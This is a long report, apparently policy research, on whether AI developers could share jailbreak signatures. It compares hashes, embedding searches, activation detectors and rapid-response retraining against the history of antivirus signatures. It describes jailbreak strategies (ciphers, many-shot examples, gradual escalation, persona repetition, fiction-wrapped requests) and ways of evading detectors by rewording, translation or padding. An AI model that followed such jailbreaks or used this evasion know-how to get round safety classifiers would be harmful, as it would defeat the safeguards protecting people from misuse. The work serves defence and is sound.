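An embedding usually contains several hundred numbers or more. To compare two of these lists, u and v, software usually computes their cosine similarity:

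cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by their lengths, so that only their direction matters. A value of 1 means they point the same way, and a value near 0 means they have little in common. Some tools report cosine distance instead, which is 1 minus the similarity.

*Vigil*, an experimental open-source prompt scanner that Swanda wrote before the Cisco system, shows the advantage over hashing. Its documentation includes a scan of a well-known three-word attack phrase. The scan returns the stored copy of the phrase at a distance of almost zero, and versions with one word replaced by a synonym at 0.03 to 0.07. A fuzzy hash based on three-word sequences would find no similarity between the phrase and those versions, because each contains only one such sequence and replacing any word changes it.

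Somebody still has to set the threshold, and a loose one would also flag harmless stories about harbour schools. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025) explains that Vigil's embedding scanner raises an alarm if any stored attack lies within the threshold. Rebuff, a similar tool, retrieves the 20 nearest entries and uses the highest similarity as its score. Vigil's developers advise against relying on one scanner. By default, Vigil flags a prompt only when its rules, its embedding search and a separate classifier all raise an alarm.

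BinaryShield's fingerprints, which start from embeddings, did much better than SimHash on the full paraphrases, with an F1 of 0.94, precision of 0.92 and recall of 0.95. But this test was easier than live filtering. Half of it consisted of pairs of unrelated harmless prompts, and a precision of 0.92 implies that the system wrongly matched about 8% of those pairs. A live service compares each prompt with every entry in the pool, so if the chance of a false match were anywhere near 8% per entry, a pool of a thousand entries would flag virtually every user.

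More generally, if a harmless prompt has a chance f of matching each entry, and the matches are independent, its chance of matching at least one of n entries is 1 − (1 − f)^n. To keep the false positive rate at 1% with 10,000 entries, f would have to be about one in a million. Company B would need a much stricter threshold than the one in the paraphrase test, so it would miss more paraphrases.

In another test, Gill and colleagues searched 100,000 mostly harmless prompts for a counterpart of each known attack. BinaryShield ranked the right prompt first 79% of the time and in the top five 93% of the time. Full embeddings did somewhat better, at 85% and 97%. This is good evidence for using BinaryShield to search old logs, where an analyst can look through the top few results. It is weaker evidence for automatic blocking, because the search always ranks some prompt first, even when the collection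 contains no attack.

Embeddings take more space to store and more time to search than hashes. A list of 768 numbers takes about 3 kilobytes, while BinaryShield's version, which keeps one bit per number, takes 96 bytes. Searching the 100,000 prompts for 968 attacks took 14.5 seconds with full embeddings and 0.38 seconds with BinaryShield. Company B also has to compute an embedding for every incoming prompt. Nova-Hunting reports that its whole similarity check takes about 50 milliseconds.

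An attacker can defeat an embedding search by changing what the text as a whole appears to be about. Surrounding the template with a long harmless passage or using a very different payload might do this. Translation also defeats the search unless the embedding model gives a text and its translation similar embeddings, and Gill and colleagues tested only English. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) compared five defences on small open models and found keyword and pattern filters the weakest. With an embedding database in place, 25–30% of attacks on the larger models tested still succeeded.

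### Patterns in a model's internal activity

The four methods so far examine text without looking inside the language model that processes it. The model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. Developers with access to the activations can look for patterns that jailbreaks share even when their wording differs.

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, ran jailbreaks and harmless prompts through eight open models and compressed the activations at each layer into 20 numbers per prompt. They then trained a simple classifier for each layer, which computes the probability that a prompt is a jailbreak as

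p = σ(w · z + b)

Here z is the compressed list, w and b are values learned from the examples, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The stored signature consists of w, b and the factors used for compression.

As a defence, the system skipped any layer where p exceeded 0.7. In a test on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed, this stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted the answers to 6 of 100 harmless prompts. Most of the 22 jailbreaks that got through told the model to adopt a persona and kept repeating the instruction. The test did not include jailbreaks generated by automated optimisation, so the result may not hold for those.

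*From static to adaptive* (2025) describes something closer to a signature database. The system stores activations from past attacks in one memory bank and those from harmless prompts in another. It searches both banks by similarity, much as Vigil searches embeddings, and adds the activations from each new attack it finds.

In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) instead write rules about a model's internal activity. They define 23 basic elements of behaviour, such as building trust, making a threat or discussing tax. To teach a detector one element, they write or generate a few hundred short examples and ask the model to revise each one while thinking about that element. They record the activations and train a small neural network to recognise them. Rules combine these elements. The rule for tax scams fires if the model both makes a threat and discusses tax at any point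 in the conversation.

The examples were in English, but the rules worked about as well in Spanish and Mandarin. For instance, the tax-scam rule caught 86% of scam conversations in English, 97% in Spanish and 98% in Mandarin. The detector added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 milliseconds the model took per token (a word or part of a word), an increase of under 1%.

False positives are a bigger problem. GAVEL wrongly flagged almost none of the harmless conversations written to resemble the scams and other misuse, but it flagged 0.8% of one collection of ordinary conversations and 8.8% of another. A public chatbot could not block 8.8% of its ordinary conversations, and probably not even 0.8%.

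To avoid these rules, an attacker would have to get the harmful result without producing the activity the rules detect. Rozenfeld and colleagues expect that to be difficult but leave testing to future work. The developer can also accidentally make the signature stop working by retraining the model, which changes its activations.

### What companies can share

Exact hashes, MinHash lists and written rules are easy to share because company B can use them without access to company A's models. The members only have to agree on how to normalise text and which hash functions to use.

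Embeddings work as shared signatures only if everyone uses the same embedding model. Vigil's documentation warns that similarity search will fail if the model that embeds the prompts differs from the one that produced the database. Two models may produce lists of different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the hundredth number in one list has no particular connection to the hundredth in the other.

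Vigil's public datasets avoid part of this problem. Each record contains the attack text, its embedding, and the name of the embedding model. A company that uses a different model can compute its own embeddings from the text, but this requires distributing the jailbreaks themselves. If a pool withheld the text, all its members would have to use the same embedding model. If they switched models, whoever still held the original prompts would have to recompute every entry. Withholding the text also gives limited protection, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct a prompt from its embedding.

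A pattern of internal activity is specific to one model. Anthropic could not apply a list of activations from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to Claude, and neither company would give the other its model. GAVEL instead shares the example texts and the rules. Each developer runs the examples through its own model, records the activations and trains its own detector. Rozenfeld and colleagues used the same texts and rules successfully on four small models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and Google. Internal-activity signatures can therefore be shared in principle, although every member has to repeat the training for each model it protects.

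### When a signature becomes a classifier

An exact hash picks out one text, apart from differences that normalisation removes. An embedding search flags every prompt x for which

min d(x, sᵢ) < τ

where the sᵢ are the stored attacks, d is the distance to each of them and τ is the threshold. As τ grows, the system blocks more prompts that nobody has ever reported as attacks. Statisticians would call this a simple nearest-neighbour classifier. The memory banks in *From static to adaptive* make the resemblance closer still, because they store harmless examples as well as attacks.

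Written rules can change in the same way. *NOVA*, a free framework for YARA-style prompt rules, allows three kinds of condition in one rule: keywords or regular expressions, similarity to a given phrase above a set threshold, and a question about the prompt that another language model answers. The third kind is a safety classifier whose instructions are written into the rule. According to Nova-Hunting, it takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds, compared with about one millisecond for keywords.

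For each prompt, Filigran's PromptIntel connector imports a pattern that matches the exact text and, where one exists, a NOVA rule. The threat-intelligence firm dogesec argues that the NOVA rule is more useful because it still fires after an attacker rewrites the prompt or adds noise. Whether it does depends on how the rule combines its conditions. One of dogesec's examples, a rule for requests to write remotely controlled programs, requires the keyword "socket" and a positive result from either the similarity check or the language model. A request that described the same program without using that word would get past the rule.

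*GuardrailAgent* (2026) uses the narrow and broad methods in separate steps. It first compares a prompt with the three most similar known jailbreaks and flags close matches. It then checks the remaining prompts against descriptions of jailbreak strategies, so that it can recognise a known technique when the wording is new. An entry for the harbour story might read "hides a forbidden question inside a fictional examination". That would cover the seaside academy and the French translation, but perhaps also a teacher's request for help with a mock exam.

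A reviewer can approve an exact hash by reading one prompt, but has to test a broad entry on a large sample of harmless traffic, as Cisco does even with its YARA rules. Test results at one company also may not predict how the entry will perform at another. NOVA users can choose which language model answers the questions in a rule, so two members could install the same entry and block different prompts.

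## What happened to signature antivirus

Antivirus companies had to choose between narrow and broad signatures decades before AI developers did. They began with signatures that matched exact patterns. When attackers learned to vary their code, the companies kept these signatures and added other kinds of detection.

### How a byte signature works

A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. The first viruses to infect files made identical copies, so they were easy to find. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) describes how antivirus researchers took each new virus apart and looked for a sequence of machine instructions that was unique to it and present in every copy. That sequence became the virus's signature, and the antivirus program searched every program file on the computer for each signature on its list.

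Searching entire files for signatures was slow on early personal computers. Most viruses were smaller than 4 kilobytes and sat at the beginning or end of the file they infected, so a scanner could find the vast majority by reading less than 8 kilobytes of each program. Later scanners started from the first instruction the computer would execute, followed any jump from there, and searched only the code at the destination.

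A long signature almost never matches by accident. A byte has 256 possible values, so if the bytes in a file were random, a 16-byte signature would match at any given position with probability 1/256¹⁶, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Short signatures match by accident much more often. The computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis noted in 2003 that an 18-gigabyte disk full of music files probably contains any given four-byte pattern. There are about 4.3 billion possible patterns and 18 billion starting positions on the disk, so each pattern should appear by accident about four times.

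### Viruses that change their code

Virus writers first got around signatures with encryption. An encrypted virus has a scrambled body and a short routine that unscrambles it when the program runs. Each copy uses a different key, so the body looks different every time. With a cipher that shifts letters along the alphabet, for example, "boat" becomes "cpbu" under one key and "dqcv" under the next. But the unscrambling routine stayed the same, so antivirus makers took their signatures from that instead. These signatures were short, so they produced more false alarms. To reduce the false alarms, scanners tried decrypting any suspicious code with simple ciphers to see whether a known virus came out.

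In 1990 Mark Washburn wrote 1260, a virus that also varied its unscrambling routine with each infection, making it the first known polymorphic virus. Two years later a virus writer known as Dark Avenger produced a mutation engine, which other people could attach to their own viruses to generate new unscrambling routines. By 1997, according to Nachenberg, the more complex engines could generate "billions of billions of billions" of different routines that all did the same job.

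When these engines change code, they have to use instructions that keep the routine working. A random change would usually crash the infected program, which would alert the user and stop the virus from spreading.

Antivirus makers initially wrote a separate detection program for each complicated engine. Writing one could take a trained analyst days or months, and the program often slowed the scanner and flagged legitimate programs as viruses. In the mid-1990s several companies adopted a better method called generic decryption. A polymorphic virus has to unscramble its body before it can do anything, and the body is always the same, however much the unscrambling routine varies. The antivirus program runs a suspicious file inside a simulated computer, where it can do no damage, and searches the simulated memory for an ordinary signature. With this method researchers could add detection for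 a new polymorphic virus within minutes or hours.

It is hard to know when to stop the simulation. Simulating each program for five minutes would catch almost every polymorphic virus, but users would not wait that long. If the scanner stops early, a virus writer can evade it by filling the start of the decryption routine with instructions that do nothing.

Metamorphic viruses have no constant body. They add, remove, reorder and replace code throughout the virus, so the simulated memory may never contain a fixed pattern to search for. Spinellis gives W32/Simile, which antivirus researchers analysed in 2002, as an example that can be very difficult to identify. Simulation can still reveal what such a program does, but the scanner then has to classify the program by its behaviour.

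### What the theory rules out

Computer scientists knew early on that no detector could be perfect. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, gave a short proof. Suppose a program D could always determine correctly whether any other program is a virus. Someone could then write a program C that runs D on C itself and infects other files only if D returns "not a virus". If D returns "virus", C infects nothing, and if D returns "not a virus", C infects other files, so D is wrong either way. D therefore cannot exist. This makes virus detection undecidable, which means that no procedure can give the right answer for every possible program.

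This conclusion is weaker than it may sound. Cohen pointed out in the same text that a suitable detector can find any particular virus, just as a suitable virus can evade any particular detector. Evans (2017) adds in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that a detector could still be right nearly all the time. Antivirus companies only have to decide how many false alarms their customers will tolerate. They can also avoid having to predict a suspicious program's behaviour by limiting what it can do, for instance by giving it a disposable copy of the file system.

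Everyday scanners have an easier task than Cohen's D, because they look for variants of viruses that somebody has already analysed. Spinellis proved that even this can be hard. His proof builds a virus around a logical formula with N true-or-false variables. Each new generation of the virus tries the next combination of values and records whether any combination so far has made the formula true. After 2ᴺ generations, a copy that has recorded "true" can exist only if the formula has a solution. A detector that could always determine whether such a copy descended from the original would therefore also solve the formula. This problem, known as satisfiability, is NP-complete, and every known method that solves all cases can take time that grows explosively with N.

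Spinellis then shows that this need not matter much. A detector could flag every program with the virus's general structure, whatever result the program has stored. It would wrongly flag copies that the virus could never produce, but no user would mind, and its running time would grow only in proportion to the length of the file. His larger concern was that viruses might eventually vary so much that any pattern loose enough to catch them would also match many legitimate programs.

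Song, Locasto and colleagues (2007), in *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode*, tried to measure that variety. Shellcode is a small piece of code that an attacker injects into a running program, and its unscrambling routine is typically 30 to 50 bytes long. The researchers generated 10,000 samples with each of six engines. Two engines left large fixed blocks of bytes in every sample, which would make good signatures. But the blocks differed between engines, so a signature for one would not work against another.

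Song and colleagues also ran an automated search for ten-byte sequences that modify nearby code, as an unscrambling routine does. After several weeks it had found about two million, spread widely over the range of possible sequences, and it was still finding more. They concluded that covering thirty-byte routines could take on the order of 2²⁴⁰ signatures. That figure is an upper limit because it counts every possible thirty-byte sequence, and most of them would not work. Many attackers used the same few ready-made engines. The researchers attributed the continued success of signatures to how quickly defenders could isolate new attacks and generate patterns for them, and they expected that advantage to fade.

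The paper recommends modelling normal traffic and treating everything else as suspicious. That may suit a web server that receives much the same requests every day, but it would be hard to apply to a chatbot, whose users ask about almost anything.

Cohen's proof does not apply directly to jailbreaks, because a program can run indefinitely but a chatbot's answer has a maximum length. A developer can always let the model finish and check the answer before the user sees it, but any automated check for harm will make some mistakes.

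### Half a million new files a day

The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky detected an average of 522,000 new malicious files a day in 2026, according to CNews' *Решения «Лаборатории Касперского» ежедневно обнаруживают 522 тыс. новых вредоносных файлов* (2026). Kaspersky's *The number of the year* (2025) reported an average of 500,000 for 2025, 7% more than in 2024. AV-TEST's *Heightened threat scenario* (2019) reported 376,639 new samples a day for 2018. AV-TEST is a separate testing institute and may count differently, so these figures give only a rough idea of growth.

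Most of these files are variants of a much smaller number of malware families. The security company Webroot reported that 97% of the malware it encountered in 2015 was unique to a single device. Webroot's *Legacy Cybersecurity Defenses Won’t Keep Pace with New Ransomware and Cryptojacking Threats* gave a figure of 93% for 2017. According to Vumetric's *Researchers observed a 125% increase in malware targeting Windows 7* (2020), Webroot's 2020 threat report gave 93.6% and called this the highest rate ever observed. That contradicts the earlier 97%, so Webroot may have changed how it counted. Webroot also had a reason to stress this problem, because it sold a product that it promoted as an improvement on traditional signatures. Still, all three figures suggest that a hash of one victim's file would usually have protected nobody else.

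These percentages probably count distinct files, which would make signatures look worse than they are. Suppose a company collects 100 malicious files, of which 93 each appear on one machine and seven each appear on 1,000. Then 93% of the files are unique, but hashes of the other seven would stop 7,000 of the 7,093 infections, or about 99%. The true distribution could be quite different. Estimating what a signature pool would achieve requires knowing how many attacks each entry would stop, which can't be worked out from the share of unique files.

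A file hash can also lose its value quickly if attackers stop using the file, although it stays correct because a file with the same contents will always be malicious. Webroot found in 2015 that many attacks began and ended within hours or minutes. AV-TEST's *Malware*, a page of running statistics, notes that many samples are active only briefly and that only a few pose a lasting threat. Neither source gives a measured half-life, but together they suggest that a hash has to reach other defenders within hours to stop most of these short attacks.

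### What the industry added

Antivirus companies responded to this variation partly by loosening their signatures. A generic signature describes what members of a malware family share and allows some bytes to vary, so one entry can cover thousands of files. Companies also kept using simulation to reach the encrypted code.

Behaviour monitoring depends less on the file's contents. It watches a running program for suspicious actions, such as rapidly encrypting a user's documents. This is difficult because, as Cohen noted in 1984, malicious programs use the same system services as legitimate ones. A compiler that builds a new version of itself even meets his definition of a virus. The antivirus program has to distinguish legitimate uses from malicious ones, and it may do so only after some damage has occurred.

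In a reputation lookup, the antivirus program looks up on the company's servers how many other computers have a file, how long it has been in circulation and who published it. Polymorphism then partly works against the attacker, because a file that nobody else has ever seen looks suspicious, though new software from small developers can look equally suspicious. Machine learning goes further by training a model on large collections of malicious and harmless files to score files that match no signature.

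*Recent Results in January 2026* (2026), a test by the Polish organisation AVLab, gives some idea of where modern products stop malware. On average, the twelve products tested blocked 100% of the 334 samples. They stopped 84% at the web layer, around the time of download, and only 2% once the malware was running. The test does not isolate the contribution of signatures, because blocking at the web layer can involve lists of dangerous web addresses as well as checks on the file. The samples are also a tiny fraction of one day's new files.

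Companies kept signatures mainly because they need little storage and computing time. At 522,000 files a day, a year of 32-byte hashes would take up about 6 gigabytes, and a lookup takes almost no time. A match also identifies the exact file, so an analyst knows what it is and what it does. eWEEK, a technology magazine, reported in 2016 that no antivirus company relied on signatures alone, but it still described them as the first line of defence.

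Signatures also stop attackers from infecting thousands of machines with the same file. According to Webroot (2018), attackers switched to automated polymorphism because defenders could quickly block a single file once it became popular. The enormous number of unique files is therefore partly a result of signatures working. But automation soon made variants easy to produce, so the extra work for attackers was probably small.

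### How little threat feeds overlap

Security companies also share or sell threat intelligence feeds, which are lists of file hashes, internet addresses and other traces of attacks. These feeds are the closest large-scale precedent for pooling jailbreak signatures. Researchers have found that feeds on the same subject share very few entries.

Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, collected 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight feeds of file hashes between December 2017 and July 2018. Some came from Facebook's ThreatExchange, through which hundreds of organisations shared data. For each feed A, the researchers calculated its exclusive contribution,

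Uniq(A) = |A \ ⋃B| / |A|

where ⋃B is everything in the other feeds of the same type. A value of 1 means that no other feed contains any of A's entries. Six of the eight hash feeds scored above 0.95, and the other two scored 0.77 and 0.72. The largest, from ThreatExchange, had 944,257 hashes, and less than 0.01% of them appeared in any of the other seven feeds. Li and colleagues suggest that this feed may concentrate on threats aimed at Facebook itself.

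The researchers could also estimate how much the feeds of scanning addresses missed. The University of California, San Diego, runs a network telescope, which records the addresses that probe a block of over 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. In three months it recorded 20.7 million addresses scanning the internet, and all the relevant feeds combined listed 1.7% of them. The feeds listed about 10% of the most active scanners, those that probed more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day. Most of the feeds typically listed a scanner one to three days after the telescope first recorded it.

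Expensive feeds do not solve the problem. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading commercial vendors in a market where subscriptions cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, but on average only 2.5–4.0% of their entries on those groups overlapped, depending on the type of entry. When both listed the same item, the later vendor listed it about a month after the other on average. The study counted two entries as matching even if they appeared almost a year apart, so a stricter comparison would have found less overlap.

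If vendor B's list were a random sample of everything these groups used, the share of vendor A's entries that B also had would equal B's share of the total. An overlap of 2.5–4.0% would then mean that each vendor had found only a few per cent of the total. The samples were not random, since the vendors had different customers and saw different attacks, so their real coverage was probably better. But even the two lists combined could have missed most of the groups' activity.

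Pooling such feeds would give every member many new entries, but it is less clear that those entries would block anything. Company B benefits from company A's entry only if the same item later reaches B, and the low overlap between feeds suggests that this may be rare. Exact identifiers are part of the problem. Two companies can see the same malware family and share no hashes, because every copy of the file is different. Developers' exact prompt hashes could overlap just as little even if they all faced the same few jailbreak templates.

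AI developers could measure how often the same jailbreaks reach more than one company before building a full database. Each could fingerprint the jailbreaks it confirmed over, say, the past six months, using the same fuzzy hash or embedding model, and count how many of another company's fingerprints also appeared in its own traffic. They would also need to record when each company saw each jailbreak. If most matches had reached the second company weeks after the first, an early warning could have helped.

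Buyers of threat intelligence still find it useful for other reasons. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who worked with paid feeds and found that poor coverage bothered them less than wasting their analysts' time. They preferred a small, carefully selected feed to a large one with more false alarms. They also used the vendors' reports to understand attackers, inform business decisions and search their own systems for intruders. These findings favour a warning service over an automatic hash list, although 14 interviews are not a representative survey.

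Antivirus companies also share whole malware samples. On VirusTotal, anyone can upload a file and see which of more than 70 antivirus scanners flag it, and security researchers routinely upload the new malware they find. Sharing samples is closer to the example library described earlier, because each company can study the file and produce its own detection. Companies have also copied each other's mistakes this way. In 2024, Jin, Kim and colleagues noted in *Sharing Cyber Threat Intelligence* that few studies had yet examined whether shared data mitigates attacks, so public evidence on how much sharing helps was still limited.

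### How far the analogy holds for jailbreaks

An AI developer has some advantages that antivirus makers never had. A malware author can install an antivirus product at home and keep altering a file until nothing detects it, and the antivirus maker may not find out. A user trying to jailbreak a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own computers, has to send every attempt to the developer. If the first fourteen rewordings of the harbour story fail and the fifteenth works, the developer has a record of all fifteen. It can search for similar prompts from other users, add the successful version to its signatures and close the account that sent it.

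The developer can also update its defences for all users at once, whereas an antivirus maker has to deliver each update to millions of computers, some of which are switched off. A shared signature could in principle take effect at every member company within minutes of its release. Before release, people would still have to confirm the jailbreak and test the signature for false positives, which would probably take much longer than distributing it.

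These advantages disappear when people download a model and run it on their own computers, since no developer sees their prompts. An attacker can also develop a jailbreak on such a model in private and then try it on a hosted one. Some jailbreaks work on models from several companies, so the hosted model's developer may see only the last few attempts.

Developers also have the advantage that a reworded jailbreak must still work on the model, just as a mutated virus must still run. The seaside academy version of the harbour story is useless to an attacker if the model detects the trick. Much as antivirus makers used simulation, developers can let the model process a prompt and examine its internal activity or answer, instead of matching the prompt's wording. The parallel is imperfect because a polymorphic virus always unscrambles to the same body, while two successful jailbreaks may produce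 quite different activity and answers.

Natural language also tolerates small changes far better than machine code does. Changing one random byte can crash a program, but changing one word in a long story usually leaves its meaning intact. A failed jailbreak also has few consequences for the attacker beyond a refusal and perhaps some attention from the developer, whereas a virus that crashes its host program may reveal the infection.

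Rewording a prompt also takes much less work than writing a mutation engine did. Nachenberg noted that most of these engines were far more complex than the viruses they disguised, but anybody can ask a chatbot to paraphrase a story. An attacker can automate the process by having one model rewrite the prompt and another check whether the answer is useful. A developer that hosts its model might notice hundreds of related attempts from one account, but it would have more trouble if the attacker spread them over many.

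A criminal who spreads malware for money usually has to infect many machines, which gives defenders many chances to find a copy and warn the remaining targets. But someone who wants instructions for a chemical weapon needs only one good answer from one model. If that person writes a new jailbreak and uses it once, a signature for it would come too late to prevent that answer. A database would mostly stop people who paste a template they found online. If Piet and colleagues are right that most jailbreaks are reusable templates, such people could still account for a large share of attempts.

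That share would probably fall if the database worked well. Malware authors largely stopped reusing identical files once defenders could block popular ones quickly, and people who publish jailbreak templates could respond with a tool that rewrites them for each user. Estimates of the database's value based on how often people reuse templates today may therefore be too high. Even so, blocking exact and near-exact copies would take so few resources that it could be worthwhile as long as some people kept pasting them.

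A shared database could also create a common weakness. Cohen argued in 1984 that if all users had identical defences, an "ultimate virus" could defeat them all, and that varied defences would be better. If every member of a pool normalises and fingerprints prompts the same way, a rewording that escapes the match at one company will escape it at all the others. Members would therefore still need their own separately trained and tuned classifiers behind the shared list.

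## Do known jailbreaks help to stop new ones?

A developer that receives another company's jailbreak can retrain its safety classifier on it, much as antivirus makers learn from shared malware samples. In laboratory tests, this works very well against close variants of known jailbreaks but badly against new kinds of attack. The practical benefit of a shared database also depends on how often the same jailbreak reaches more than one company, and nobody has published that figure.

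### Learning from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, ran the closest test so far. They started from the observation that attackers had publicly broken even strong new defences within hours of release. They proposed that developers should watch for successful jailbreaks and quickly block everything similar, instead of trying to build a defence that never fails. Their benchmark contains six attack strategies:

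- an attacking model rewrites the request repeatedly until the target model answers
- the request is part of a fill-in task, such as a table to complete
- the prompt asks the model to attach a warning to harmful answers instead of refusing
- the prompt contains many examples of a model complying with harmful requests
- the conversation moves gradually towards the forbidden subject
- the request is in a cipher

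Peng and colleagues gave the defence a few successful examples of each strategy, or only one in the hardest version. They then measured attack success on two sets of new prompts. One set applied the same strategies to 100 different harmful requests. The other used variants that were not among the defence's examples, such as a different cipher.

One example is very little to learn from, so a language model first wrote 1,000 imitations for each strategy. It summarised how the example worked and then applied the same trick to other harmful requests. From the harbour story, it might produce an entrance test at a flying school that asks for a paper aeroplane. The five defences used this material in different ways:

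| Defence | How it uses the examples and imitations |
|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Continues training a safety classifier on them |
| Text rules | A language model writes regular expressions and revises them until they catch the attacks and few harmless prompts |
| Embedding classifier | Trains a simple classifier on the embeddings of the prompts |
| Examples in context | Shows the safety classifier the five most similar known attacks each time it judges a prompt |
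| Defensive suffix | Adds text to every user's prompt that should neutralise the attack |

The retrained classifier did best. After seeing one example of each strategy, it cut attack success more than 240-fold on the same strategies and more than 15-fold on the unseen variants. These are averages over three protected models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The text rules also cut success more than 15-fold on the same strategies, but both they and the embedding classifier did much worse on the variants. Rules describe wording, so it isn't surprising that they generalise less well than a classifier trained on a thousand different wordings.

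Much of the benefit came from the imitations. When Peng and colleagues retrained the classifier on copies of the single example, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over both test sets. With the full set of imitations, the rate fell to about 1.3%. Attack success fell by only about half for the rules and the embedding classifier. Using a more capable model to write the imitations helped the retrained classifier somewhat, but the number of imitations mattered more.

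Company B can write a thousand imitations of the harbour story if company A sends the text, but none if it sends only a hash. The result therefore supports including an example library in the pool. The library could be small, since one good example per strategy helped a lot.

The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before, because Peng and colleagues set its threshold to keep that number about the same. But they took the harmless prompts for training and testing from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations, and they acknowledge that the classifier may have done well partly because it had adapted to that collection. A company would have to repeat the retraining and testing on its own traffic.

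### What the test assumed

The benchmark assumes that a developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after the model has answered. In the experiments, another language model made that judgement. A real developer has to find a few successful jailbreaks among billions of conversations, and can't use the ones it misses as examples.

Rapid response also assumes that the first few failures are tolerable. Peng and colleagues write that it suits misuse that takes many exchanges, or attackers who try a jailbreak on something minor before moving on to something dangerous. They warn that attackers who know how the system works might design attacks to evade it, which the benchmark didn't test.

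A more important limit for a shared database is that every test prompt used one of the six strategies the defence had already seen. The 15-fold reduction therefore measures how well known jailbreaks help to stop others that use the same strategy. The benchmark did not test the defence against a new strategy.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rapid Poison* that Anthropic now uses the method in the safeguards for its more capable models and that OpenAI has proposed a similar approach using AI agents. They also found that someone who can submit jailbreaks to such a system may be able to corrupt the retraining.

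*DARWIN* (2026) describes a guardrail that keeps retraining on jailbreaks invented by another system, instead of waiting for real attacks. It caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe items across nine benchmarks, more than any fixed guardrail in the comparison, though that average doesn't include harmless prompts wrongly blocked. If a developer can generate a good supply of attacks in-house, it has less need of other companies' examples. A shared pool would then be most useful for attacks that the generator fails to invent.

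### Ten months of changing jailbreaks

Peng and colleagues tested one round of learning, while Piet and colleagues studied a longer period, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained only on the first month and never updated eventually missed 5.5% of jailbreaks.

Retraining the detector each week reduced the number of jailbreaks it missed. The detector labelled the new prompts itself, and the researchers retrained it on those labels without any human checking. With false positives at 0.1%, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the fixed detector. Retraining on correct labels did no better. However, a detector that began with one week of human-labelled data instead of a month could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%.

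Detecting jailbreaks in these data is easier than in live traffic because nobody was adapting to the detector and most of the jailbreaks are simulated. Piet and colleagues took 76 templates from the JailbreakChat website and drew ten a day, favouring those with many votes or a fast-growing number of votes. They gave almost every prompt its own harmful request. With about 3,000 draws, each template appears about 39 times on average, so the detector was often tested on templates it had already seen. The 99.7% therefore best describes performance against people who copy popular jailbreaks.

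The retrained detector missed most successful attacks of an entirely different kind. Piet and colleagues tested it on two families of jailbreaks generated by automated search, neither of which appeared in the training data. It caught 10% of the successful attacks from one family and 14% from the other. Their separate behavioural check, which tests whether a suspected template also works with other harmful requests, caught 51% and 79%.

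These results suggest a fairly narrow role for sharing. A company can keep up with slowly changing jailbreaks by retraining on its own traffic, and gains little from anyone else's. But its detector may miss nearly all of a new family, so an example from a company that has already found that family could be very valuable. The behavioural check is one way for the first company to find a new family. Because the check is slower and has more false positives, Piet and colleagues suggest using it to flag possible new threats for analysts.

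### How often people reuse jailbreaks

A shared example helps only if the attack turns up somewhere else. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied how jailbreaks spread, using 1,405 collected from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. It grouped the prompts by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, and found 131 families.

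Most jailbreak families hardly spread. Over 90% contained fewer than nine prompts, and a typical small family came from two accounts, appeared in two places and lasted 42 days. The 11 largest families averaged 24 accounts, seven places and 208 days. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 79% did so only once, while 28 kept refining and posting them for more than 100 days.

A pool could therefore cover the most widely shared families with a short list, but the many small families would each need an entry and might never reach a second company. Shen and colleagues counted posts rather than uses, however, so a template posted once might have had ten thousand users or none.

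In their data, jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the prompt-sharing websites 23 days later on average. One family took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users asked each other not to post it publicly, where developers might see it. Developers who waited for that family to become public would have missed months of use, and a private exchange between developers could have given a much earlier warning.

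OpenAI's November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 shows roughly what a defence against known templates can do. Jailbreaks from the 11 largest families succeeded 10% of the time on average, down from 67% on the June version. The new version refused even to add one and one when the question came inside a known jailbreak, so it was probably reacting to the template. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it.

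They then reworded the jailbreaks automatically, which raised average success to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. That is a large loss of protection, but about half of the original reduction from 67% remained even with the most effective rewording method. Some of that remaining reduction may not be due to the safeguard, because rewording can itself make a jailbreak less effective.

Jailbreaks by experts are reusable too. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards, including through Anthropic's bug bounty. All 28 are templates, so a simple program can insert a new request without using a language model. Nineteen encode both the request and the answer in a cipher. A signature could still match any fixed instructions around the encoded request, but matching would be harder if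 the attacker changed those instructions as well.

### Whether one jailbreak works on several companies' models

In 2023 the answer was often yes. Shen and colleagues took jailbreak prompts, mostly written for ChatGPT, and tested them on five other models. The best prompt for each model succeeded at least 91% of the time, and five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One of the other models, Dolly, answered 86% of the forbidden questions without any jailbreak, so a high success rate on Dolly is little evidence that a jailbreak worked.

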